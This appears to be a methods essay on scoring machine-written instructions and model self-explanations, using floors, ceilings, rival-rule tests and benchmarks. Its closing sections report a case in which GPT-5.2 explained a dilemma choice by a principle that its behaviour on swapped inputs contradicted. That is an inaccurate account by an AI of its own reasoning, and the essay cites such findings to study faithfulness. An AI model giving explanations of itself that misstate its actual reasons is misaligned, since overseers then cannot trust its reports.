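Neither study strictly measures execution accuracy. o3 had the example grids while it applied its own rule, and GPT-4o had the example lists while it wrote its programs, so a correct output could have come more from the examples than from the rule. The model judge may also have made mistakes, since nobody compared its verdicts with human ones.

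### Why an average is a poor remedy

Averaging the similarity and execution scores hides differences that determine what to check next. Three instructions with similarity and execution scores of 90 and 10, 50 and 50, and 10 and 90 all average 50. The first may have one wrong word, or its executor may be unable to do the task. The third may be a good paraphrase, or meaningless text that triggers the right output.

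An average of the two scores also depends on arbitrary choices of scale. GPT-3 DaVinci scored 14.6 on BERTScore and 6.5 on execution accuracy, while InstructGPT Curie scored 10.7 and 8.8. DaVinci has the higher average, 10.6 to 9.8. But those BERTScores are almost certainly rescaled. If random sentences scored 83 before rescaling, the raw scores would be about 85.5 and 84.8, and Curie would lead 46.8 to 46.0 with the same instructions and outputs.

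Taking the lower of the two scores would flag disagreements between them, but it would also give a low score to every correct paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. It is better to report both scores and find out why they differ.

### An empty floor and a gold ceiling

An execution score is easier to interpret between two reference points. The *floor* is the executor's accuracy with an empty instruction, and it reveals lenient metrics and tasks that the executor can guess from the input. The *ceiling* is its accuracy with the gold instructions, and it reveals weak executors and strict metrics. The normalized score is the share of the distance between them that the induced instruction covers:

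Normalized score = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The numbers below are invented. All three instructions have a raw accuracy of 60%.

| Invented task | Floor | Accuracy | Ceiling | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 90% | 50/80 ≈ 0.63 |
| B | 55% | 60% | 95% | 5/40 ≈ 0.13 |
| C | 5% | 60% | 65% | 55/60 ≈ 0.92 |

The 60% on task B is weak evidence that the instruction helps, because the executor gets 55% with no useful instruction. If each figure came from a separate set of 100 inputs, the standard error of that five-point gap would be about seven points, so the instruction may add nothing. On task C, the executor does almost as well with the machine-written instruction as with a correct one.

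The formula becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. With a floor of 88% and a ceiling of 92%, one more correct answer in 100 raises the score by 0.25. Researchers can't use such a task to tell good instructions from bad ones, so they should drop it or change the executor.

Honovich and colleagues measured a ceiling, the score with the human reference instructions, but not a floor, the score with an empty instruction. Different empty texts can also trigger different default behaviour, as with the accidental passives, so it is safer to try several and use the highest score as the floor.

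Research on models' explanations of their own answers already uses floors. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), one model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model saw the question and answer, then predicted the first model's answer to a similar new question, once without the explanation, as a floor, and once with it. The new questions used real records, such as patient profiles, that differed from the original in at most two features.

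Their score is (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without). It uses 1 as the maximum accuracy, presumably because nobody has a verified explanation to use as a gold standard. Task C would score 0.58 under this stricter standard. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement.

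*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also has the predictor answer first without the explanation, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with both people and models. The score without the explanation is a floor, and it can account for an entire result. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods that turn a model's internal activity into text. On some tasks, the text seemed to add nothing to what a model could work out from the original input.

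### Inputs that separate rival rules

A floor doesn't reveal a wrong rule that happens to give the right answers. Detecting one requires test inputs for which the wrong rule and the correct rule give different answers. A researcher can list the likely rules, compute each one's answer for a large pool of inputs, and score the instruction separately on the inputs where the answers differ.

In one of the grid puzzles, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least frequent colour codes, sort them and return the second smallest, which fitted the demonstrations and gave the right output on the test grid. A row coded 1, 2, 3 gives 2 under both rules, but 3, 1, 2 gives 1 under the intended rule and 2 under Claude's.

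Changing one feature of an existing input is often enough to show what affects the executor's answer. In Larger Animal, changing "koala, snail" to "snail, koala" should not change the answer. If it does, the executor is responding to the order of the animals.

OpenHypBench, the benchmark in *Searching for What Matters*, does this systematically for claims about data. A system sees only a table and an outcome, such as whether customers leave, and proposes causes. One claim might be that going more than 47 days without a purchase raises the chance of leaving by six percentage points. The evaluator holds the program that generated the data, so it can set the number of days directly, regenerate everything that depends on it and measure the effect:

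Effect = average outcome when the cause is set to one value − average outcome when it is set to another

Each test uses 60,000 paired samples. A variable that merely correlates with a real cause has no effect, because setting it by hand breaks the correlation. To pass, a claimed effect size must be within 10% of the measured effect.

*Precision* is the share of a system's distinct claims that pass this test. *Recall* is the share of the 351 planted causes that the system recovers. A model makes the final judgment on whether a claim matches a planted cause. The benchmark tests claims both by their consequences and against a reference, so a true claim outside the planted set still counts toward precision. The table shows five of the nine methods.

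| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HypAgent, introduced with the benchmark | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Claude Code, which can analyse the full table | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Language model given a ranking of predictive variables | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Language model given summaries and sample rows | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Strongest correlations | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The second and third methods recovered almost the same share of planted causes, but Claude Code's claims were true about 1.5 times as often. Recall alone would not have shown that difference. Correlations scored near zero partly because the benchmark's format requires conditions and effect sizes, which that method doesn't work out.

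HypAgent missed 172 planted causes. For 119 of them, it had found a relevant variable but got the form of the relationship or the size of the effect wrong. An induced instruction that has the right subject but one wrong word fails similarly.

OpenHypBench also avoids having an executor correct bad instructions, because a program tests each claim in a fixed format. But only claims that pass the intervention test can count toward recall, so the two scores aren't independent. The benchmark can't be used to measure how many false claims closely resemble a planted one.

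### Editing the instruction

A researcher can test whether the executor follows the instruction at all by changing a decisive part and checking whether the outputs change. For the Sentence Similarity task, InstructGPT wrote an instruction to rate two sentences from 0 to 5, "with 5 being a perfect match". Changing this to "with 0 being a perfect match" should turn every 5 into a 0 and every 4 into a 1. If the ratings stay the same, the original score doesn't show that the executor used the stated scale.

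A second edit should change the wording but keep the meaning. If many outputs then change, the score depends on the phrasing. Honovich and colleagues report neither test. Farajidizaji and Raina's reversed instructions are a large-scale version of the first test, and their larger models mostly passed it.

An executor that passes may still silently correct a careless rule, such as "add an 's'". A better way to test for this is to use inputs where following the rule literally gives the wrong answer.

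### A second executor and a blind reader

Testing with a second executor shows whether a result depends on the model that follows the text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour, then tested whether five other models predicted that behaviour better with the explanations than with only the transcript. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, and so they helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones. A test with one weak predictor would have shown an improvement.

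Two executors can still make the same lucky guess, so somebody also has to read the instruction. The reader should see the instruction and the task but not the scores, since a reader who knows that an instruction scored 95% may excuse its mistakes. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026) uses a model judge this way to compare machine-written detection rules. The judge is not given reference answers, execution results, or the name of the method that produced each rule. It checks whether a rule keeps the required conditions, then whether it is technically correct, then whether it adds anything unsupported.

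A judge's prompt should also specify how strict to be about scope. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a model states the rule behind sets of three numbers, and the judge is told to ignore wording but reject any rule that is broader or narrower than the true one. "Increasing even numbers" would therefore fail if the true rule were "increasing numbers". This strictness is right for checking a description, but it would also reject a narrower rule that works on every input the user will have.

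Human readers also disagree with each other. When four people independently classified 192 of the grid-puzzle rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70. Kappa uses the same normalization, with chance agreement as the floor and perfect agreement as the ceiling, and these figures imply a floor of about 49%.

### Which score should lead

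Execution accuracy should be the main criterion for choosing a prompt, and similarity to a human's wording doesn't matter. Accuracy should be measured with the model that will run the prompt, on new inputs that resemble real use. The highest-scoring prompt is still worth reading, because a shortcut such as choosing the animal with the longer name is easy to spot in the text but may not show up in the score.

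Normalized execution accuracy, averaged over several executors, should be the main score for comparing systems that write instructions. None of the executors should come from the systems being compared. Similarity should be reported in a separate column. If the two scores rank the systems differently, readers who don't know which system wrote each instruction can decide the ranking by judging a random sample from each system. If the instructions are meant for people, the readers' judgments should take priority over both scores.

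Neither standard score is enough to show that a sentence describes what a model has learned, because both compare the sentence with the intended task, and the model may have learned something else. Suppose the intended task is to pick the larger of two animals, but a model has learned to pick the one with the longer name. "Write the animal with the longer name" describes that model correctly, but it differs from the gold instruction and gives the wrong answer for a cow and a butterfly.

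The main score for this claim should be how well the sentence predicts the model's own answers, including its mistakes, on inputs where rival rules give different answers. Mayne and colleagues give an example of a description that fails this test. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

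Models' explanations of themselves also predicted their behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This comparison is a useful extra control because another model can write a plausible explanation from the question and answer alone. If a model's explanation of itself predicts its behaviour no better than another model's, it gives no evidence that the model has special knowledge of itself.
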